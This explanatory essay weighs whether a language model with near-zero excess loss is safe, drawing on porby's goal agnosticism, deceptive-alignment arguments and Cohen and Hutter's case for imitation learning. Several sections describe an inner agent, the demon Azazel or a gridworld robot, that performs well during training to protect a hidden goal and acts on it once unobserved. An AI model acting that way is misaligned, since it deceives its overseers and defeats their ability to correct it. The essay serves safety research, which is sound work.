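# How much safety near-perfect next-token prediction guarantees for language models

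## What a language model is trained to do, and the safety claim made for it

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a piece of text. Companies build these models in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous collection of writing and code, which produces a base model. In post-training, the company trains the base model further, on examples of good answers or with rewards for good results, until it works as an assistant or as an agent that carries out tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

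Some people who work on AI safety think pretraining, the first stage of training, offers protection. Pretraining penalises a model whenever its predictions differ from real text. Suppose it accidentally produced a goal-directed process inside the model, with plans of its own. To act on those plans, the process would have to change the model's output, which would make the predictions worse, so training would push against it. They argue that if this pressure is strong enough, a model that predicts almost perfectly is safe.

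### Tokens, training and loss

A program first splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. All the model does is assign each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Pretraining starts with a network whose weights, billions of adjustable numbers, are random. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the step that is then repeated. The training program takes a sequence of tokens from the data, and at each position the model assigns probabilities to the next token based only on the earlier ones. The program computes a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the actual sequence, and adjusts the weights to make that sequence slightly more probable. The hope is that the regularities the network learns this way will also help it predict text it has not seen.

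The loss itself is simple to compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Do the same for every token and average the results:

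loss = −(1/T) × Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, and q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is the average number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help, which is why Pachocki treats "predictor" and "compressor" as the same thing.

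A trained model generates text one token at a time. Given a prompt, it returns probabilities for the next token, and separate software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The new token is added to the text that the model uses to produce the next one (Wollowski, 2024, *Large Language Models*, course slides). Developers can adjust the selection to favour likelier tokens, or always take the likeliest. Even if they don't, generation differs from pretraining because, after the first token is picked, the model's input includes tokens it produced itself, whereas in pretraining every input token came from the data.

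### The entropy floor and excess loss

No predictor can bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero, because people do not write predictably enough. Take a collection of council minutes in which the words "The motion was" lead to only two possible tokens, "carried" nine times in ten and "defeated" once in ten. The best possible model gives them exactly those probabilities. Its average loss at that point is

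−0.9 × log 0.9 − 0.1 × log 0.1 = 0.325

and nothing can do better without knowing how the vote went. That lowest reachable figure is the entropy floor. Any other pair of probabilities scores worse, and the difference is the excess loss.

| Model's probabilities for "carried" / "defeated" | Loss | Entropy floor | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.362 | 0.325 | 0.037 |
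| 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.409 | 0.325 | 0.084 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The model in the third row favours the most likely token, but its overconfidence raises its loss, because one time in ten the next token is one to which it gave a probability of only 0.02. The loss is lowest, on average, when a model's probabilities match the true ones.

The same split holds for text in general. The excess loss at a given point is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability in the data and q is the probability the model gives it. This sum, called the KL divergence of the model from the data, is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) concludes that the optimum of this kind of training is the true distribution of the text,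 but adds that no real training run can be expected to reach it because the optimisation, the data and the network are all limited.

Near-zero excess loss is much easier to reason about than to check. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a given word does not show how much of it is floor and how much is excess, and that finding out would require asking people how they would have continued the text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, but a falling loss does not show where the floor is. Figures from different companies are also hard to compare because, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*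 (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes, a different tokenizer or data set changes the score.

### What a prompt selects

A conditional distribution gives the probabilities of what comes next after a particular text. "The food was" has one in which "delicious" and "bland" are likely, and "The motion was" has a different one. A language model is in effect a compact way of storing a huge number of these distributions, and a prompt picks out one of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, nearly all of them gibberish that nobody has ever written.

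Pretraining scores the model on a tiny part of that range. The loss is an average over contexts taken from real text, as defined in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025). The preceding tokens come from the data, and the model is scored only on its prediction of what follows. Each context is weighted by its share of the data, so what the model does in a context that never occurs there has no effect on the loss.

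A model's behaviour in such places depends on how it generalises. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) accept that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, we cannot safely do anything with it, because its behaviour outside the training distribution could be arbitrary. Their proposals also assume that the model has learned how the world gives rise to the text in its training data and applies the same understanding to a new prompt.

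A base model may not respond even to a familiar prompt as the user intended. Adam Scherlis, in *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs*, imagines someone asking a base model "How do we solve world hunger?" and getting back a list of twenty more hard questions. This may be an excellent prediction, since such questions often appear in lists. Post-training exists largely to make the model answer the question instead. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a system card, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to think before they answer. Reinforcement learning selects outputs for the reward they earn, so a low pretraining loss describes the base model before this training, and not necessarily the model that results.

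### The model, the inner agent and the character

Three different things can seem to be "the AI" when a language model produces a sentence, and much of the dispute about safety depends on which one people mean.

The model is the whole network, which maps a preceding text to probabilities. Its training objective leaves much about its inner workings open. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares the objective with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic is thinking about arithmetic. Similarly, a network trained to predict tokens may contain any machinery that predicts them well. Hubinger and colleagues list candidates including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a general model of the world, and a deceptive agent trying to gain power.

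That last candidate is an inner agent, a goal-directed process with its own aims that training might produce inside a model. Scherlis's example is a demon, Azazel, who wants ten trillion paperclips. Training searches for a program that predicts text well and happens to find one that simulates Azazel, tells him that he is inside a language model, and outputs whatever he chooses. Azazel is clever, so he predicts each token as accurately as he can, and training keeps the program. Later, when he can tell from the prompts that training is over and that people rely on the model for important decisions, he stops predicting and starts working towards paperclips. The demon illustrates a process that predicts well as a means to something else.

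A simulated character is a person or an AI whose words the model predicts, such as Darth Vader when the prompt is a Star Wars script, or the Helpful Assistant in a chat window. Characters have goals, and a model can write those goals out convincingly without sharing them. In *FAQ what the heck is goal agnosticism*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer porby argues that playing a character narrows the model's output to what that character would say, while the underlying system remains the process that does the narrowing. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Scientist AI* that a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, relative to the text it learned from, though it will often behave like an agent because the people it imitates are agents. The paper adds that instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the software around a model can easily make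 the model goal-directed.

An inner agent and a character could produce the same threatening sentence, but the loss would differ between the two cases. Predicting the sentence adds no excess loss if the data would contain it at that point, but if the inner agent, Azazel, inserts it where the data would have had something else, he increases the excess loss, provided training scores him on that context.

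### The claim and its two steps

The safety claim can now be put exactly. *If a model's excess loss is near zero, an inner agent cannot express its own aims in what the model outputs, so the model is safe.*

That sentence contains two inferences. One is that low loss implies little deviation, where a deviation is a difference between the model's conditional distribution and that of the data. This inference has mathematical support, since excess loss is itself a measure of deviation, averaged over the contexts in the data. An agent that wants something from the world has to make some tokens more likely than they would otherwise be, and the average includes this change.

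porby gives the inference its purest form in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*. Imagine an ideal predictor, with no systematic deviation from well-calibrated predictions. Then "there is no room for instrumental behavior", meaning behaviour that serves some goal beyond the current prediction, because any such behaviour would appear as a bias in some output. The idealisation asks for more than a good score. It excludes bias in the predictor's outputs generally, where a measured loss is an average over one body of text. porby also has to rule out self-fulfilling prophecies, cases in which several different predictions would each come true once made and the predictor could pick the one it liked.

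The other inference, from little deviation to safety, assumes that output matching the data is harmless, or at least harmless enough. This is a claim about the world that no theorem about loss establishes. porby does not assert it, and warns that even an ideal predictor can output dangerous sequences and can pursue goals across a stretch of text without having goals as a model. The bolder conclusion does circulate, though. In *Janus simulators*, Alexander asks whether superintelligences that resembled GPT would be dangerous, and one answer he sets out is that a pure predictor would not be, but a predictor trained into simulating an agent would.

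Whether the claim holds depends on three questions, which the council minutes can illustrate. The first is how much deviation remains when the excess loss is small but not zero. An inner agent that doubled the probability of "defeated" would add 0.037 to the loss each time the phrase came up. If the phrase comes up once in a million tokens, the average loss rises by less than a ten-millionth. Determining how much an agent could achieve within such a margin requires a proper bound.

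A language model's average prediction error covers text as people wrote it, such as a council's minutes, but people may also sample from the model in contexts unlike that text. For example, a user may ask it to run the council's accounts for a month. The context then grows with every action the model takes and resembles nothing in the council's archive.

Those distributions can include harmful text as well as harmless text. Some minutes record a vote on a footpath, but others might record a treasurer explaining in detail how to hide a payment from the auditors. A model with no excess loss would continue that explanation as competently as the treasurer.

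## The case that training pressure keeps a predictor free of goals of its own

A loss figure measures how well a finished model predicts, so anyone who argues that a near-perfect predictor has no hidden aims must also explain how training would keep them out. The LessWrong writer porby, who proposed the ideal predictor, developed such an explanation in several posts in 2023.

### Goal agnosticism

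In the *FAQ*, porby calls a system "goal agnostic" if it meets two conditions:

- A random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimiser, meaning a highly capable process that works to bring about some state of the world and resists correction.
- The system has no unconditional preferences about the world outside it.

porby means "negligible" strictly, and one in a thousand would be far too high. The comparison in the *FAQ* is with guessing a block of text from its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can work back to the original. A sample that tells a story about somebody choosing lunch is harmless. A working simulation of a brilliant scientist bent on destroying the world would count as dangerous.

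A preference is unconditional if the system has it whatever the input. An agent with an unconditional preference for paperclips wants them in every conversation. A predictor given twenty moves of a chess game will produce moves that look like attempts to win, but if it is given half a recipe, it will produce the other half. In porby's view, the system as a whole has preferences only about which output should follow which input. It satisfies them by producing the output, so it has no use for money or for preventing shutdown.

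porby counts a system as goal agnostic only if no description in terms of unconditional preferences fits it. Finding a rule of the form "given this input, produce that output" that fits the system proves nothing, porby says, because some enormous rule of that form fits any agent, including a paperclip maximiser. porby accepts that real systems may only come close to meeting this standard.

### Chess and antichess

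In antichess, a player wins by losing all their pieces. Suppose a company trains a predictor on the games of one chess player and one antichess player, and the antichess player's preference for losing pieces somewhat affects the model's predictions about ordinary chess.

The leak costs accuracy. Take a position in which the chess player's queen is under attack, and treat the choice of whether to save it as a single token. In the data, the player saves the queen 95% of the time. The model, because of the leak, gives this 85%. Its excess loss at that point is

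0.95 × log(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.15) = 0.051

Training then raises the model's log-odds of saving the queen until the gap between the two probabilities closes. The average size of the push equals that gap, here 0.10. Meanwhile, the antichess games keep strengthening the preference for losing pieces in the contexts where it predicts correctly. Both pressures lead to a preference that is active only when the game is antichess. porby thinks small adjustments to the weights can easily find this solution.

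porby then widens the data. Add go, then every other game at every level of skill, then everything people write, then the behaviour of computer programs and the logs of physical experiments. An unconditional preference would have to suit all of these at once. A chess player and an antichess player might still share a wish for the game to finish, but a thermometer log has no wishes to share. The more varied the sources, the fewer preferences they could have in common, and porby puts the chance of an unconditional preference growing up gradually within such a broad training distribution at effectively zero.

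The argument depends heavily on that breadth. porby concedes that a model trained to predict one particular person in every situation would not be goal agnostic, because people have goals and an exact copy of a person's behaviour has the same consequences as the original. Real pretraining data is broader than one person's behaviour but narrower than the whole universe of programs, and much of it comes from people. porby is fairly relaxed about a predictor trained on all humans that ends up with whatever values they all share, since everyone would endorse those values. But Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think that training a model to imitate what humans have made plausibly leads it to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, which nearly every human author shares. The chess argument implies that such a drive will stay tied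 to contexts where something humanlike is speaking, but those contexts include most of what people use language models for.

Training might also leave a slight unconditional preference, which a capable model might build on as it resolved contradictions among its preferences. porby addresses this worry in *One path to coherence*. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can escape the contradiction by giving up one of the three preferences, or by making each depend on the context, so that it picks A when the choice is between A and B. porby argues that the second repair is the simplest for a predictor, because it already has many context-dependent preferences, and a new preference about the world in general would conflict with many of them. porby does not claim that training reaches the ideal, and notes that competition could work against it, because agents that look after their own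 resources outlast agents that don't.

### Credit for one token at a time

A model could also come to want good predictions for their own sake. That sounds harmless until the model starts arranging matters so that its later predictions are easier. porby's answer is that next-token training gives no credit for this. For a sequence of two tokens, the total loss is

−log q(x₁) − log q(x₂ | x₁)

The x₁ in the second term comes from the data, whatever the model predicted. Suppose the model shifts probability from "carried" to "defeated" in the council minutes because the text after "defeated" is easier to predict. The first term rises on average, but the second does not change, because the context for the next prediction is still the word the clerk wrote. The bias therefore increases the total loss on average.

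porby contrasts this with reinforcement learning that rewards the number of correct predictions over a whole episode. Let the model write the word itself and continue from there, with one point for every token that a judge accepts. Say it usually gets five of the next ten tokens right after "carried", but after "defeated" a stock sentence follows and it gets all ten. With the same odds for the vote as before, "carried" earns 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 points on average and "defeated" earns 0.1 + 10 = 10.1. Reinforcement learning will make "defeated" more likely, and the model will have learned to set itself easy questions.

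In *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, porby argues that rewarding every output leaves fewer goals compatible with training than giving a reward only at the end. The *FAQ* illustrates this with a simulated two-legged figure learning to walk. If the only reward is 100 points for getting 100 units along the track, the figure may flop there like a fish, or exploit a bug in the simulator and shoot sideways at Mach 7. If the reward also scores every movement for its resemblance to a human's, the result will probably look like walking. Next-token loss is an extreme case of this second kind of training because it scores every token.

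This argument is convincing about a model's outputs but less convincing about its internal computations. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, later predictions use computations made at earlier tokens, and the loss on the later tokens adjusts those computations too. Training can therefore favour a network that prepares for later tokens while it is still working on the current one, even if this makes the current prediction slightly worse. Training rewards this preparation as long as it stays internal. The preparation doesn't steer the world, because it never has to appear in the text.

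The argument also requires that the model's outputs have no influence on its training data. Bengio and colleagues make this a design rule for their proposed predictor. Nobody may use its deployed outputs to generate training updates, and the consequences of those outputs may not determine which predictor comes next. A company would break this rule if it trained its next model on the current model's conversations that had pleased users. Training would then start to credit earlier tokens for later results.

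porby also doubts that the loss is enough if the network has too much room. The *FAQ* imagines one that contains an entire simulated world. Each input arrives there as a scroll, and a hero spends years fighting through a labyrinth to bring back another scroll with 50,257 runes on it, from which the network reads off its prediction. The loss function is the ordinary one. Yet a wizard in that world might guess what was going on and start making plans. porby expects networks like today's, with little space between input and output, to lose anything irrelevant to prediction.

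### An agent that predicts well in order to act later

Every unwanted preference considered so far has been detectable because it made a prediction worse. Azazel, the demon who predicts well until training is over, would not be detectable this way. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use the term deceptive alignment for a system with a goal of its own that performs well because it understands that training would otherwise modify it.

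Their example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is corner B. It plays five rounds, and training can modify it only after the first two. If it heads for B in the first round, training rewrites its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three rounds. A robot that knows the rules and cares about all five rounds will therefore go to A in both training rounds. Even if it couldn't tell which round it was in, it would do better going to B at random some of the time than every time.

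Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions that such an agent must meet. Its goal must extend beyond the next change to its weights, since otherwise it has no reason to protect that goal. It must have some model of what training selects for. It must also expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because the agent acts to stop it.

The chess argument fails if that agent is inside a language model. The agent's preference is unconditional, but in pretraining it still predicts chess moves in chess and antichess moves in antichess, because doing so protects it. The preference therefore causes no prediction errors for training to correct. The agent's loss can equal that of an honest predictor, and the two would differ only in contexts where the agent judged it safe to act. Worse, the 2019 paper suggests that the agent's goal might then "crystallize". Since the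 goal no longer affects the outputs, training puts almost no pressure on it to change.

The paper argues only that this could happen, and its examples involve agents trained by reward. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) complain that people have applied the conclusion to imitation learning without anyone arguing that it holds there.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues found the case for deception substantially weaker for predictors. They compared how much a model that already understands the world would have to store to represent different goals. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for such a model, so it might more easily settle on some simple goal and work out during training what its overseers want. "Predict the next token" is about as simple as a goal can be, so deception would save little or no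 storage. Next-token loss also does nothing directly to encourage long-term goals, and knowing that it is a language model in training helps a model only slightly in predicting most text.

They qualify all of this. A predictor still has to represent where its data comes from and how that source would behave in unfamiliar circumstances, and a deceptive model might avoid this added complexity. To predict humans well, a predictor also has to contain mechanisms for long-term planning, because humans plan. Training might then lead the model to use those mechanisms for goals of its own, which they think is especially likely once reinforcement learning begins.

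### Would training catch the agent early?

porby's reply concentrates on the time before the agent is clever enough to hide. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, changes a network in small steps that reduce the loss. An agent that grew up this way would have to pass through a stage in which it had the wrong goal but no idea that it was in training. At that stage the goal would affect its predictions, and training would correct it.

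In the most likely exception to this that porby can think of, good prediction requires a general-purpose planner that the network can easily point at different targets, and much of the network comes to rely on it. As the planner improves, it becomes able to understand that it is in training, but at first it uses this only to predict. Then something changes its target from "predict X" to "achieve Y, and predict X in training for the sake of Y", too quickly for training to respond. porby strongly doubts that training tends to produce such a planner, that the change would be so quick, and that a planner with this harder job would still predict as well as before.

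David Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that a model that gives only slight weight to the future gains nothing from deception, since any benefit would come only after much more training. But giving weight to anything besides the current prediction already makes the model slightly worse at predicting. The first steps towards a long-term goal therefore reduce accuracy, and their benefit comes too late for gradient descent to reinforce them.

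This argument about gradients seems right to me for a goal that develops slowly, but it is weaker for a sudden change of target.

If porby's planner understands its situation, it gives the same predictions on the training data just before and just after the change, so the loss is the same. Training can then act only against the extra computation the pretence requires. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues noted that this computation might be small compared with what a hard task requires, and that even an inefficient arrangement can persist if no series of small improvements leads out of it. This leaves porby's claim that the change will almost never happen, because nothing in training favours it. That is plausible, but it is a guess about which networks are close to which others, and nobody has mapped them.

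porby's argument also depends on training removing bad goals before the model understands training. According to the 2023 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues, this safe period could be long for a predictor but should eventually end. A model that understands its own place in the world can better predict machine-learning papers, the text of other AIs and the choices of whoever assembled its data, and gaining that understanding eventually becomes the most efficient way left to reduce the loss. This is a problem for a claim about near-perfect prediction, because the last reductions in loss are the most likely to require self-knowledge.

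A goal might instead appear only on inputs unlike any in training, where the loss doesn't constrain the model's behaviour. porby expects mostly noise there, with occasional agent-like behaviour, and sees no reason for those cases to share a goal. A single hidden agent could coordinate them, but anyone proposing one would have to explain how training produced it.

### Would an idle agent survive?

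Cohen and Hutter mainly argue that a good imitator of humans would not do what no human has ever done. In their argument against deceptive alignment, they assume the deceptive agent already exists and ask how it spends its time.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the network must contain a part that works out what a human would write, the imitator. If the network also contains an agent with goals of its own, the agent's only useful contribution during training is to let the imitator's answer through. A part that always returns "yes" contributes no more than a constant, and its weights would be more useful for something else, such as spotting exceptions that the imitator misses. Training should therefore weaken the agent or repurpose its weights. Approving the imitator's answers doesn't stop training from changing the agent's weights, and blocking those answers makes the predictions worse.

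If the agent and the imitator share weights, Cohen and Hutter expect the same thing to happen more slowly. Their analogy is a network trained to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a piece of music. If training on music stops, the network gradually loses the ability to name artists as the shared weights adapt to pictures.

Cohen and Hutter's argument starts from the same observation as the 2019 paper, that the agent's goal has no effect on the outputs. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that training leaves such a goal alone, while Cohen and Hutter see it as spare capacity that training tends to reclaim. Which of them is right depends on how strongly and how quickly training reclaims unused weights. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step unless the gradient of the loss counteracts it. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting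 of 0.1, a weight that nothing else affects loses a hundred-thousandth of its value per step, so after 100,000 steps it still has 37% of its original size. An agent that formed early in pretraining might well fade, but one that formed near the end could still be there when pretraining finishes. The closest tests of this are experiments in which researchers plant a hidden trigger in a model and then train it further.

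The reply also works best if the agent is a separate part of the network. The 2019 paper warns against this picture and uses "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that carries out a search. If the model needs a planner to predict people who plan, it uses that planner throughout training. Only whatever directs the planner at the wrong goal goes unused, and that might be a small part of the network. The paper also speculates that a deceptive agent could make itself brittle, so that any change to its goal would damage its predictions. Cohen and Hutter think the agent has far too little control over the updates to do this. They don't consider their own argument conclusive, because it depends on the architecture, and they put more trust in arguments that don't.

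Their other objection is that a deceptive agent needs beliefs that pretraining doesn't require. It must believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its current outputs will affect its later self, and that its outputs will eventually affect the world. An agent can help with prediction equally well while treating each calculation as its whole environment, with nothing afterwards. This makes the deceptive agent more elaborate than the 2019 argument suggests but doesn't rule it out, especially in a model that has read a great deal about how companies train language models.

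Evan Hubinger worked on both the 2019 and the 2023 papers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he recalls that in early 2024 he gave a 5 to 10% chance that scaling up pretrained models would, on its own, produce catastrophic misalignment. That estimate is low for someone who helped introduce the idea of deceptive alignment, but it is still far above what porby means by negligible.

### What porby concedes

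Even if all of porby's arguments succeed, they would establish little about safety. The *FAQ* illustrates this with a machine that combines InertBot, which does nothing, and DevilBot, which produces whatever leads to the worst possible outcome. A switch selects which one runs. The machine meets the second condition for goal agnosticism because what it pursues depends on the switch, so it has no unconditional preferences about the world. But if someone selects DevilBot, the machine probably won't let them switch it back.

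The machine fails the first condition, because a random setting gives DevilBot half the time. porby thinks a large language model does much better. Its prompt works like a switch with perhaps 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, one of which is DevilBot, so nobody will select it by accident. But users deliberately look for prompts that produce capable, purposeful behaviour, and some will look for DevilBot. porby accepts that goal agnosticism does nothing by itself to stop misuse, and regards misuse as an extreme danger.

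The property doesn't extend to simulated characters, and porby expects trouble if developers apply strong optimisation to one without great care. A predictor trained only on text that brings about a catastrophe will bring one about, and so will a broadly trained predictor whose prompt narrows it to the same text. porby advises against both. Later training can also undo the property. The *FAQ* singles out heavy reinforcement learning with rare, distant rewards, which may reward many kinds of intermediate aims that nobody chose.

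porby claims that the danger would then have to come from a prompt, the data or later training, which would make it easier to handle. A predictor with no aims of its own has no motive to disguise its internal workings from researchers who inspect them. For the same reason, simple automatic monitors on its outputs would have a better chance of working. porby is about 90% confident that reality will be closer to this picture than to the critics', but offers no proof. porby says small experiments can't establish that future language models will be goal agnostic, but that one pointing the other way would be "a huge update".

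## The case that a good imitator of humans will not cause a catastrophe

If porby is right, a broadly trained predictor has no aims of its own, and its safety depends on what it predicts. Writing in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind consider an advanced system trained to imitate humans. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation, easy to tell from a real human, whereas an advanced system should imitate humans well.

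This supports inferring safety from little deviation, for one kind of data. The argument covers only a narrow kind of catastrophe and doesn't rule out fraud or help with weapons, because humans do both. Cohen and Hutter also restrict it to imitation. They think agents trained to plan over long periods as competently as possible could well cause extinction, and they want regulators to restrict those agents and treat imitators separately. The argument therefore covers a base model but not the assistant that a company makes from it with reinforcement learning. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues warn in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025) that keeping the trained model close to its base model is not a reliable safeguard.

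### A theorem about asking for help

An imitator can be accurate on average and still make one mistake that changes everything afterwards. Most theorems about imitation deal with this by assuming that the world restarts after each attempt, which suits a driver who gets a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop that assumption. In their setting, a demonstrator is the person or process to copy, and an imitator gradually takes over the demonstrator's work in an environment that never resets. At each step the imitator does the following:

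1. It holds a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight. The list can be infinite. It might contain every program that runs within some time limit, with more weight on shorter ones.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of the models that gave that action a high probability.
3. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those it takes seriously. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
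4. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives, and it takes the action with that probability. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to act.

Say the demonstrator is a council treasurer with an invoice to deal with, and α is 0.01.

| | Weight | Pay it | Hold it | Divert the money |
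|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.600 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.300 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.099 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Model D | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Lowest among A, B and C | | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |

The imitator drops Model D because its weight is too low. The lowest probabilities that the remaining models assign to each action add up to 0.90, so the imitator asks the treasurer one time in ten. It never diverts the money on its own, because two of the remaining models assign zero probability to the treasurer doing so.

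If model A is the true one, the treasurer holds an invoice with probability 0.10. With the imitator in charge, the probability is 0.11, of which 0.10 comes from its own choices and 0.1 × 0.10 from the times it asks. In general, while the true model is among those kept, any action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator, where θ is the chance of asking at that step. Over a long run these factors multiply, so the bound on disasters depends on how quickly the imitator can stop asking.

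Cohen and colleagues prove that it does ask less and less. Let w be the weight that the true model had at the start. The chance that the true model ever drops out of the kept set is at most α/w. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so requests become rare, though they may never stop completely. From this they derive their main result, which they call "Preserving Unlikeliness". Take any bad event that might happen within t steps. As its probability under the demonstrator goes to zero, so does the bound on its probability under the imitator, provided the true model stays in the kept set. An event that the demonstrator would never cause, the imitator never causes either.

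The bound falls very slowly as p, the event's probability under the demonstrator, shrinks. It is roughly proportional to t²s divided by the cube of log(1/p). With two possible actions, 1,000 steps, α = 0.001 and a generous w of 0.1, it drops below one only when p has about 346,000 zeros after the decimal point. A bound of one or more rules nothing out, so here it gives no useful limit for a disaster that the demonstrator would cause with probability one in a billion. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved.

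In a toy example, the imitator did far better than the bound guarantees. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or roughly once in every 25 recommendations, and no client quit.

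The theorem requires the true demonstrator to be on the imitator's list. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person. Designers must also set α well below w, and there is no general method for estimating w. The result about bad events also requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. A client who trusts the treasurer's emails but not a machine's would violate this condition.

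Ordinary pretraining provides hardly any of this. The imitator in the theorem is cautious because it compares many models and acts only where they agree, but a language model has one set of weights and gives one set of probabilities. Those probabilities add up to one, so none is left for asking a demonstrator what to do. There is also no one to ask, because the demonstrators are the millions of people who wrote the training text. Developers could run several networks and call in a person when the networks disagree, as some researchers on imitation have done, but that is a different system from a base model. The theorem shows that an imitator can be safe in a world without restarts, but it doesn't show that a network is safe just because its loss is low.

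### Planners inside the imitator

Cohen and Hutter spend most of their article on six objections. All six, including deceptive alignment, describe ways a system trained only to imitate might do something no human would.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested in 2008 that good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to attend to and think about. Those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so the part of the system that directs attention will try to gain it.

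Cohen and Hutter reply, much as they do to deceptive alignment, that this part can do its job while treating the current calculation as its whole environment. The part may contain a lot of information about the outside world, since this helps to predict people who live there. But none of its choices has affected that world before the calculation ended, because engineers build computers so that calculations don't disturb anything outside the machine.

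One could object that a thorough knowledge of Earth includes the computer that runs the model. Cohen and Hutter answer that such knowledge covers only the choices that the part of the model that plans actually makes. To plan, this part must also work out what would follow from choices it doesn't make, which requires an extra assumption about how a hypothetical choice enters the physical world.

I think the short horizon of the goal is a better reason to reject the objection. The part's goal is to make one accurate prediction, and taking over the world would take too long to improve the prediction of the next token. This is less reassuring once a model works as an agent, because its outputs run commands and the results come back in its context, which gives it plenty of evidence that its choices affect the world.

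In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that if an imitator can simulate a human working out how to achieve something, then the imitator itself contains the ability to work that out. The danger, as Cohen and Hutter reconstruct it, is that this planning subroutine will find that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its goals.

Proponents of this case argue that a planner is a function that takes a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and returns a plan. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money. The planner returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something types those keystrokes. Producing the plan would also carry it out only if the available actions were to write values into the memory that holds the planner's answer. Imitating human planning never involves a planning problem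 with those actions, because humans don't face one.

This defeats the argument as Yudkowsky stated it, because he established that the model has an ability but not that the ability would be used. Some other process, such as a deceptive agent, might still misuse the planner. Software also often types the predicted keystrokes. An agent that predicts a person's emails and sends them is carrying out that person's plan, so the outcome depends on whether a human would make that plan and could make it work.

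### Learning a simpler version of human planning

David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that an imitator will learn only approximately how humans plan. A human may plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something. The imitator might learn to plan without the limit, which would make it more dangerous. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, this could happen because "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would".

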